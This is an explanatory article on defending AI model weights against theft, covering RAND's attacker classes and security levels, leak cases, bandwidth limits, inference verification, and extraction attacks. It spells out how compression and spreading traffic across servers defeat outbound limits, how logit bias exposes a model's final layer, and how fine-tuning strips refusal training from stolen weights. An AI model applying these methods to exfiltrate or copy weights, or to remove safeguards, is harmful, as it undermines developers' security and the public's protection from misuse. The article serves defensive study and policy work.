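# Protecting AI model weights from theft: obfuscation, watermarking and confidential computing on GPUs

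## What model weights are and how they can be taken

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during its training. A large language model has billions of them, sometimes trillions, and together with the model's architecture (the plan of its layers and how they connect) they are enough to run it. Companies that sell access to their models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights on servers they own or rent and send customers only the answers. Protecting weights means stopping other people from obtaining them, making a stolen copy useless, or at least being able to show later where a copy came from.

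*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat apps and programming interfaces (APIs), to "open-weight" models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download. Theft is a problem for developers who keep their weights private, because guarding a copy is pointless once the weights are published.

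### How a model uses its weights

A neural network works in layers, and most of the arithmetic in a layer is matrix multiplication. The input is a table of numbers, $X$, with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. The layer's weights form a second table, $W$. The layer computes

$$Y = XW, \qquad Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik}W_{kj}$$

so that each output number is a sum over one row of the input, with one column of $W$ fixing how much each entry counts. Take a single token with the row (2, 1), and a $W$ whose rows are (3, 0) and (−1, 4). The first output is 2·3 + 1·(−1) = 5 and the second is 2·0 + 1·4 = 4. In a large model the row has thousands of entries instead of two. A square $W$ with 8,192 rows holds 67 million weights, and a model has hundreds of matrices.

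The network applies simple non-linear functions between multiplications, because without them a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication. Each multiplication on its own is linear, so anyone who sees enough of its inputs and outputs can solve for the weights. If the inputs form a square, invertible matrix $X$ and the outputs are $Y = XW$, then $W = X^{-1}Y$.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose layers combine attention, which mixes information across tokens, with further processing of each token on its own. After the last layer every token has a row of numbers called its hidden state. To choose the next token, the model multiplies the hidden state of the latest token, $h$, by an output matrix $U$ with one column for every entry in the vocabulary, often 100,000 or more:

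$$z = hU, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The scores $z$ are the logits. The second formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. The software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, which gives an outsider partial information about the model's last multiplication.

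A model uses its weights to generate each new token (all of them, or in some designs a selection that changes from token to token). The hardware must therefore hold the weights in usable form for as long as the model is in service, so they can be locked away only when nobody is using the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. This is consistent with an estimate by the US research organisation RAND (2024) that the weights of frontier models (the most capable of their time) reach terabytes.

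Someone studying or attacking a model may have white-box access, which means they can see the weights and the values inside the network, or black-box access, which means they can only send queries and read the answers. A customer of a closed model has black-box access, and would gain white-box access by stealing the weights.

### Where the weights sit, and who can reach them

Training saves a model's weights to a storage system in files called checkpoints. This makes the weights easier to guard than the methods used to produce them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can isolate weights on secured servers, while its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Those with access to the files include employees with the right permissions, the storage system's administrators, the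 cloud company if the storage is rented, and anyone who has stolen credentials from one of these.

To deploy the model, the developer copies the files over a network to the data centres that will answer queries. Anyone who controls a cable or switch along the way can record the traffic, but proper encryption makes the recording unreadable. The server then loads the weights into its main memory, where the administrator of the operating system can read them. On a rented machine, the cloud company can also read them through the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones.

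From main memory the weights cross a connection called the PCIe bus into the memory of the GPU, the processor that does the multiplying, and they stay there for as long as the service runs. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, trace this last stretch and describe three kinds of attacker who could reach the weights without breaking into the serving software:

- another tenant or machine in the same data centre, working over the management network or through a modified driver;
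- another customer's GPU on the same high-speed interconnect;
- a person in the building who attaches a recording device to the bus.

For the modified driver and the recording device, they cite attacks that earlier researchers carried out, one of which rebuilt a neural network without loss from bus traffic alone. For the neighbouring GPU, they claim only "potential visibility". They are also proposing a defence against these attackers, so they have an interest in presenting the danger as serious. Their observation about memory layout is still useful. Standard serving software places weights in large continuous blocks, in a predictable order, so an attacker who gets only raw bytes can work out where each layer begins. Those bytes are unencrypted even under NVIDIA's confidential computing, which, as Jain and colleagues describe it, controls who may read the GPU's memory but does not encrypt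 the contents.

Some models run on the customer's own hardware, such as a phone, a car or a hospital server. In this case, the possible thief owns the machine, controls its operating system and has no time limit. The developer can ship the weights as an encrypted file, but the device has to decrypt them to use them.

### Why theft matters

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. A model of several terabytes needs a rack of GPUs, but running it costs far less than training it. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

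That difference is the commercial reason to protect weights. A competitor who has them can sell the same service without having paid for the research, data or training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them. If a company's model is its only product, theft could put it out of business.

Theft of the weights also creates a safety risk for people other than the developer. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building weapons, and this training is part of the weights. A thief can remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of the unwanted behaviour. Other safeguards, such as filters on questions and answers or the suspension of abusive accounts, run on the developer's servers and are not included in the stolen copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026),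 a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could then redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. The owner cannot make anyone install a fix, and cannot recall the copies. Similarly, when hosting sites delete an open-weight model, this deters casual users, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* motivated people can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere.

How much harm a theft adds depends on what is already available for free. The same report put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a rival state could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage by stealing weights. That estimate looks high if the rival can legally download a model as good as last year's best. The short gap is a good argument against spending much to guard an old model, but it doesn't weaken the case for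 guarding the newest one, especially if that model can do something dangerous that no open model can.

The two reasons call for different amounts of protection and, to some extent, different kinds. A company left to itself will spend in proportion to what it stands to lose, which mostly excludes harm to strangers. Proof of theft is very useful to a company that wants to sue a competitor, but much less useful against a criminal group or an intelligence service that runs the model in private and would ignore a court anyway.

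### Three routes

A thief can copy the weight files, which is usually called exfiltration. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) uses the term for attacks in which someone compromises the data centre that hosts the weights. An employee who walks out with a disk also gets an exact copy. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), the defender benefits because weights are large and a model server does predictable work, multiplying matrices and sending out text. The thief's main advantage is that users call a popular model an enormous number of times each day, so there is always plenty of outbound traffic in which to hide the weights.

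Whether the weights of a leading model have ever been stolen depends on whether a leak counts as theft. RAND wrote in 2024 of one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025. In November 2026, Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses, disclosed that intruders had accessed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same disclosure, specifies that these included unfinished model weights. Unfinished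 customer models are far from frontier systems, but the intruders did reach weights that customers had entrusted to another company's servers.

**Reconstructing the model from its answers.** In this kind of theft, the attacker never enters the owner's systems. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) defines model extraction as replicating a proprietary model through a limited number of queries. The term covers two methods. In parameter extraction, the attacker calculates actual weights, using the kind of algebra shown above. In distillation, the attacker trains a second model on the first model's answers until it has much of the same ability, though its weights are its own. The model under attack is called the victim model, and the imitation is called the surrogate. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity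 Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

An attacker close to the machine can record data passing over the bus or probe the memory directly. A subtler method is to use a side channel, which is information that leaks from the way a computation runs, such as how long it takes, how much power the chip draws, what radio waves the chip emits and which parts of memory it accesses. If the power used by a multiplication varies slightly with the numbers being multiplied, an attacker can work out the weights by combining enough readings, even though no single reading contains one.

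The routes overlap in practice, and RAND's catalogue of 38 attack methods has entries for all of them.

### What the defences aim at

Defenders can try to prevent theft, make stolen weights useless to the thief, or prove afterwards that a model was stolen.

Encryption, which makes data readable only to the holder of a key, serves the first two aims and can be applied in three situations. Encryption at rest protects files on a disk from someone who steals the disk, but not from an intruder who logs in as a user with the key. Encryption in transit protects data as it crosses a network or a bus. Encryption in use is the hardest, because the data must stay unreadable to outsiders while a processor computes with them. Some cryptographic methods compute directly on encrypted numbers, but they are very slow. A faster method is to decrypt the numbers only inside a part of the hardware that outsiders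 cannot read.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose code and data the computer's own operating system and administrator should be unable to read or change. It lets a developer run a model on someone else's computer. The developer then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the computer's owner. NVIDIA has offered a version that includes the GPU since its Hopper generation.

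Attestation lets a developer tell a real enclave from a fake one. The chip uses a key that its manufacturer has vouched for to sign a report that identifies its hardware, software and settings. The developer checks the report remotely and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights.

Weight obfuscation lets most of the computation run on unprotected hardware. The owner transforms the weights so that an untrusted processor can compute with them while their true values stay hidden. In a very simple version, the owner shuffles the columns of $W$ in a secret order. The processor then returns the right numbers in the wrong order (4, 5 instead of 5, 4 in the example above), and a small trusted component restores the original order. A thief who copies the shuffled matrix without knowing the secret order gets a model that produces nonsense.

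Watermarks and fingerprints serve the third aim. A watermark is something the owner deliberately puts into a model so they can recognise it later. It can be a secret pattern in the weights, which the owner needs white-box access to read. It can also be a set of secret prompts that the model has learned to answer oddly, which the owner can test without access to the weights. Many papers call these secret prompts a "fingerprint". An intrinsic fingerprint is a trait that nobody inserted and that models derived from the original tend to keep. All of these identify a model, whereas the better-known watermarks in AI-generated text and images identify what a model has produced.

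| Defence | Aim | Against copied files | Against reconstruction from answers | Against reading of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight obfuscation | Make the taken weights useless | Works if the thief gets only the transformed copy | No effect | Hides true values on the untrusted processor |
| Enclaves on GPUs | Prevent the taking | Work if the files are encrypted and only an attested enclave gets the key | No effect | Block the host's software; weaker against physical attack |
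| Watermarks and fingerprints | Prove the taking afterwards | The mark travels with the copy | Marks in the weights are lost; marks in behaviour sometimes carry over | The mark survives if the recovered weights are accurate |

The table lists no defense that prevents an attacker from reconstructing a model from its answers. Obfuscation and enclaves leave those answers unchanged because paying customers need them to be correct, and the hardware cannot distinguish a customer from an attacker who is distilling the model. Preventing this kind of theft has to happen at the API, by limiting how many queries an account may make and how much detail each answer contains.

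## Copying the weight files: intruders, insiders and limits on outbound data

Most plans for guarding weight files start from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which gave developers and governments a common scale for ranking attackers and defences. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and searched for real-world evidence of each kind of attack.

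RAND's researchers identified 38 methods of attack ("attack vectors") in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a copy left in a less protected place. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and side channels, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and pressure on people. The list extends to a military takeover of the building. The researchers included a method if they found a real case, if most of the specialists who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several of those specialists vouched for cases that remain secret.

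### What each class of attacker can do

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. For each class, it estimates how likely one operation is to succeed with each of 38 attack methods. The table shows three of these methods.

| Class | Typical attackers | Resources for one operation | Bribing staff or gaining their cooperation | Finding a less secure copy | Using a side channel |
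|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 person, days, $1,000 | up to 20% | 20–40% | up to 20% |
| OC2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | 1 person, weeks, $10,000 | up to 20% | 20–40% | up to 20% |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | 10 people, months, $1 million (insiders have less, but start with access) | 60–80% | 40–60% | up to 20% |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 60–80% | over 80% | 20–40% |
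| OC5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | over 80% | over 80% | 40–60% |

These figures assume the victim is an average technology company with only basic security, and they count an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. If bribery has a 60–80% chance of success, the chance of losing the model is therefore much lower. RAND also scores each class of attacker by the member best at each method, so the OC3 figure for bribery may reflect the abilities of a crime syndicate rather than those of a lone disgruntled employee.

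The figures are also expert judgement, as RAND acknowledges. Most of the specialists commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND used what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions, and ignored an estimate only when known cases contradicted it. The specialists mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the three weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed much more about states, and their answers on side channels varied especially widely. RAND thinks the estimates may be too low for the strongest attackers, because most of what states do never becomes public.

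At least one estimate is out of date. In 2024 RAND gave an OC4 operation a 20–40% chance of success with distillation, but warned that this could change quickly. In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had documented several Chinese entities using distillation at scale. It added that distillation bypasses the insider-threat programmes and other defences that US companies have built around their weights (CNAS, 2026).

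### Five levels of security

RAND matches each class of attacker (OC1 to OC5) with a security level (SL1 to SL5). An SL3 system can probably stop OC3 attackers and must also meet the requirements of SL1 and SL2. The assurance for SL5 is weaker, in that someone could "plausibly" claim it stops most OC5 operations.

SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using a good cloud provider and following standard advice on passwords and updates. At SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them, and logs sensitive uses. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

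SL3 deals with insiders mainly by limiting what they can do with their access. Staff work with the model through a software interface that lets them run it but makes copying the weights difficult, and certain actions need more than one person's approval. Some of the specialists thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

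From SL4 upwards, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. It asks for hardware-enforced limits on outbound data and, "when available", for confidential computing in hardware enclaves. RAND added that qualifier because it judged the technology promising but not ready for production in mid-2024. Confidential computing was still one of only two measures that the specialists overwhelmingly supported, along with well-built basic security.

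SL5 adds a requirement to store the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. It also needs eight independent layers of security, compared with four for SL4 and two for SL3. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

Public estimates put the leading developers around SL3. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) judged that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, describes frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. In its 2026 follow-up on algorithmic insights, RAND says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

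None of these estimates is an audit. Thiergart said that the estimate was personal and that companies do not publish the information. Thiergart also co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people who want US developers to be able to adopt SL5 by about 2028, and so has a reason to stress the gap. But the estimates agree with one another, and none implies that a developer could keep out a determined state. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, expects that without a special effort SL5 will arrive only after AI has begun to automate AI research.

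### Leaks and thefts on record

The best-known loss of weights followed authorized sharing rather than a break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and began sending the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and the files spread from there.

The Mistral leak of January 2024 was similar. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of the company's older models. In both cases the developer had already sent the leaked copy to outsiders, so stronger security at Meta or Mistral would have made little difference. Sending out fewer copies might have helped, or sending them in a form that only approved hardware could use.

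Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whose prosecution often comes up in discussions of weight theft, took confidential documents rather than weights. According to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. The department does not mention weights. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

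In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), but the trade-secret convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to twelve months less a day and ordered to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

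Ding had legitimate access and copied files for about a year using an ordinary cloud account. An insider at an SL2 company could try the same with a weight file, though a file that large would be far easier to notice than a few thousand pages.

Several incidents in 2026 came close to the weights of well-known models without reaching them:

- In March, Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code Leak* (2026) records the incident. The code runs on top of a model and does not contain one.
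- In April, a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, explains that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where the model was from what it knew of the company's past practice. They were able to use the model, which is a long way from holding a copy.

Attackers can also get in through a supplier, as they did at Fireworks AI, where intruders reached unfinished customer models. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), the second of the company's two October breaches began at an outside cloud provider that hosted its research machines. From there the attackers got onto Fireworks' development machines and ran their own software. RAND had put a crime syndicate's chance of succeeding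 with an attack through "services and equipment the organization uses" at 60–80%.

As of December 2026, no frontier developer has publicly confirmed that an intruder or employee stole its weights. This is limited evidence that weights are secure. RAND points out that most long-running intrusions by advanced groups go undetected for years, and a company that discovered a theft would have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

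### Using the size of the weights against the thief

A thief who has got past every other defence still has to move the file. If a model has $N$ parameters stored at $b$ bits each, and the outbound connection carries $r$ bits per second, copying takes

$$t = \frac{N \times b}{r}$$

seconds. One trillion parameters at one byte (8 bits) each make one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second, which many homes have, carries that in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. At 1 megabit per second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

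Anthropic limits the outbound bandwidth of the computing environments that hold its model weights. It announced the measure in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections alongside its Claude Opus 4 model. Unlike most security measures, the limit works without recognising the thief. An intruder who has a valid password and encrypts the stolen file still has to send the same number of bits. If copying the file takes three months instead of an afternoon, the security team has three months to notice the theft.

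Some of RAND's specialists considered limits on output extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. A machine that only stores weights rarely needs to send data out, so its limit can be very low. A system that serves customers needs enough bandwidth for all their answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* uses the example of a service with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, which averages about 93 megabits per second. A limit that allowed this traffic would also let a thief who took over the whole stream copy out a terabyte of weights in a day. Developers also need fast links to copy weights between their own data centres.

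Compression weakens the limit further. Storing each weight at lower precision makes the file smaller but the model somewhat worse. A company that sells a model cares about its quality and how quickly the compressed version runs, while a thief can accept a slightly worse model and spend days unpacking the file after it arrives. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reports that attackers who take advantage of this could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. Weights usually take up 16 bits each, so a factor of 16 leaves one bit per weight.

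| Outbound rate | 8 bits per weight (1 TB) | 4 bits per weight (500 GB) | 1 bit per weight (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days | 12 days |

By the same calculation, a factor of 100 would cut the slowest case to about two days. A developer who bases the limit on the size of the file on its own disks will badly overestimate how much time it has.

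The other weakness is that the limit caps the rate of transfer, not the total. A thief who uses only 1 per cent of a limit of 1,000 gigabytes a day can take 125 gigabytes in less than two weeks and a terabyte in 100 days. An attacker who controlled 10,000 servers could take a terabyte by sending only 100 megabytes from each, which takes 13 minutes at 1 megabit per second. A limit on each machine therefore achieves little without a limit on the whole site and a running total of the data sent to each destination over weeks and months.

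Bandwidth limits also don't protect small secrets. Two thousand pages of plain text, about as much as Ding took, are roughly six megabytes and would take less than a minute to send over a 1-megabit-per-second connection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some valuable methods fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and they recommend dividing such knowledge among staff so that few people hold all of it.

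### Checking that the answers are genuine

A service cannot block its own answers, so even with a limit on bandwidth, someone who has taken control of the server can hide pieces of the weights in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, co-written by a member of Anthropic's staff, proposes checking whether the answers are what the model would have produced.

The check is possible because text generation can be repeated. The random numbers used to pick each token come from a formula with a starting value called a seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same text. A second, more tightly secured server takes the prompt, the finished answer and the seed. It runs its own copy of the model over the prompt and answer, recomputes the probabilities at every position, and uses the seed to repeat the random choice. If the first server sent the model's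 output unaltered, the recomputed tokens should match the ones it sent.

They do not match perfectly, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and now and then a tiny difference changes which token is chosen. Much of the paper is about measuring this normal variation, so that the verifier can estimate how likely each token was to come from a properly working server and flag the unlikely ones. To avoid being flagged, an attacker can deviate only as much as ordinary rounding would, and the paper derives upper bounds on how much information could leave that way.

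The researchers tested the method on open-weight models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to under 0.5%, which slows a thief down by a factor of at least 200. With one terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of one.

That is a large improvement, but the 200-day figure is for an uncompressed terabyte. If the weights were compressed to 125 gigabytes, the same leak would take about 25 days. The paper also gives inconsistent false-alarm rates. The abstract says below 10⁻², or 1%, while the main text says 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. A million checks would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second, and a security team could investigate only the smaller number by hand.

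The paper describes the overhead for a provider as minimal. Because the verifier already has the whole answer, it can process every token in parallel, typically handling 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second as the server did when writing the answer. That implies very roughly a tenth to a third more computing if the provider checks everything. Of the alternatives, a cryptographic proof that the server computed correctly gives the strongest guarantee, but it takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token on models the size of Llama 2, which is too slow for any commercial service. One drawback of recomputing is that the verification server holds another copy of the weights and needs guarding too.

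The method protects only one outbound connection, so it does not stop an employee who copies the weights to a disk or an intruder who finds another connection. The tests also used models far smaller than the ones most worth stealing. The paper describes it as a step from SL3 towards SL4, which seems fair. If a developer replaces its best model every few months, a thief who needs most of a year to copy the weights ends up with an outdated model, so that much delay may be enough for commercial purposes. It would not be enough for a model with dangerous abilities, which stay dangerous after a better model comes out.

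### Duties in law and company policy

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. Neither law names a RAND level or any particular measure. California's incident-reporting rule covers the theft of weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

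Company policies are more specific, though the companies write them and can change them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and lists the security of weights among the elements they share. Companies usually commit to stronger protection for a model's weights once the model can do something sufficiently dangerous. Google DeepMind states its recommended protections in terms of RAND's levels, so outsiders at least have a fixed standard to hold it to.

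## Reconstructing a model from its answers: parameter extraction and distillation

A customer who can only send prompts to a closed model and read the replies may still be able to calculate some of its weights. Researchers have used this method, called parameter extraction, to recover a single layer of some older commercial models. It is much easier to use the replies to train another model to behave like the closed one. This is called distillation, and it is the method that developers and governments now complain about.

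### Solving for weights exactly

Anyone who sees the inputs and outputs of one multiplication can solve for its weights, as shown earlier with $W = X^{-1}Y$. But a customer sees only the first layer's input and the last layer's output, and the non-linear steps in between prevent them from applying this algebra directly.

An attacker can get around this in many small networks because they use ReLU, a non-linear function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a neuron (one unit in a layer) computes max(0, 3x − 6), its output stays at zero until x reaches 2, then rises by 3 each time x increases by 1. An attacker who varies x in small steps finds a corner at 2 and a slope of 3, which give the weight (3) and the offset (−6). A network with many neurons has many corners, and the change in slope at each one reveals the weights of the neuron that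 produced it, up to a scaling factor. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can use the same procedure on the next.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) traces this work to 2019, when Milli and colleagues showed that someone who could measure the slopes of a two-layer ReLU network could copy it almost bit for bit. Later attacks reached deeper but still very small networks. These attacks do not work on language models. A prompt consists of whole tokens, so an attacker cannot change the input by a tiny amount. Most language models use smooth functions, which lack the corners that the attacks rely on. Language models also contain attention and other parts that the attacks cannot handle, they are far larger, and their APIs round the numbers they return.

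### Recovering the last layer

Carlini and colleagues started from the other end of the model, with the multiplication $z = hU$ that turns the final hidden state $h$ into logits. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, $h$ has length $d = 8{,}192$ and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the 32,000 logits cannot vary freely because they depend on only 8,192 numbers.

A toy model shows what this gives away. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the hidden state has two entries, and

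$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden state (2, 1) gives the logits (2, 1, 3), and (−1, 4) gives (−1, 4, 3). The third logit is the sum of the first two for every prompt, so all possible logit vectors lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. An attacker who collects hundreds of them finds only two independent directions and concludes that $d = 2$ without seeing a hidden state.

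For a real model, the attacker sends $n$ random prompts and stacks the resulting logit vectors as the rows of a table $Q$. If $H$ is the table of the $n$ hidden states, then

$$Q = HU$$

and $Q$ can have at most $d$ independent rows, however large $n$ becomes. To count them, the attacker computes the singular values of $Q$, which measure how widely its rows spread in each independent direction. In exact arithmetic, all but $d$ of them would be zero. Rounding leaves the others slightly above zero, so the attacker looks for the place where the values suddenly drop. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models whose true width they knew. In five cases they were off by at most one. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, has a width of 768 and they measured 757, but they found that the model really does use only 757 dimensions.

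The same calculation yields the weights in $U$, with one ambiguity. In the toy case, the attacker can use the two answers (2, 1, 3) and (−1, 4, 3) as a stand-in for the two rows of $U$. They span the same plane, and they equal $GU$, where $G$ is the table of the two hidden states. The attacker doesn't know $G$, and the answers can't reveal it, because

$$HU = (HG^{-1})(GU)$$

for any invertible $G$. A model with altered hidden states and a correspondingly altered last layer would give exactly the same logits. Carlini and colleagues proved that for an ordinary transformer no number of queries can remove this ambiguity completely.

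### Getting logits out of a commercial API

No commercial API that they knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a "logit bias" to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. Together these two features were enough. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to four unlikely tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the token $R$ that would normally have come first. The softmax subtracts the same amount from every score, so that amount cancels when the attacker compares two log-probabilities $y$:

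$$y_i - y_R = (z_i + B) - z_R$$

The attacker knows $B$ and can therefore calculate how far token $i$ lies below $R$. Each query reveals four logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. By making the model repeat a chosen token, the researchers could get several rounds of logits from one query.

With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models as they stood in January 2024.

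| Model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total, and then deleted it. Once they had allowed for the unknown $G$, the extracted weights matched the real ones with an average error below 0.001.

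OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. A provider can stop the attack by removing logit bias or replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens. Refusing only queries that use both logit bias and log-probabilities is a weaker defence, because Carlini and colleagues could also recover logits by adjusting biases until the top token changed, at roughly ten times the cost. For babbage's last layer, that would have raised the cost from $12 to about $120, still too little to deter a serious attacker.

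The main protection is that one layer is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA, the output matrix holds 262 million weights, about 0.4% of the total. An attacker who has this matrix also learns the final hidden state for each prompt, in the same scrambled form, but dozens of non-linear layers produced that state, and the method does not work on them. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for recovering more layers and no immediate practical use for the stolen one, beyond what its width suggests about the model's size.

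Research on extraction from text-only APIs has largely focused on training an imitation of the model rather than calculating its weights. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compares six extraction attacks on language models, all of which take this approach.

### Training an imitation

In the simplest form of distillation, the distiller sends the victim model many prompts and fine-tunes the surrogate (often called the student) on the answers. The student can differ from the victim model in size and architecture. Log-probabilities would help, but plain text is enough, so the API changes of 2024 made no difference to distillation.

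Public accusations multiplied in 2026. According to the policy site Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a heavy but legitimate user could easily match.

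On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued the memorandum *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes Kratsios on "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, companies and the government are to share information and coordinate their defences, and officials are to explore ways of holding the foreign actors responsible. China's embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

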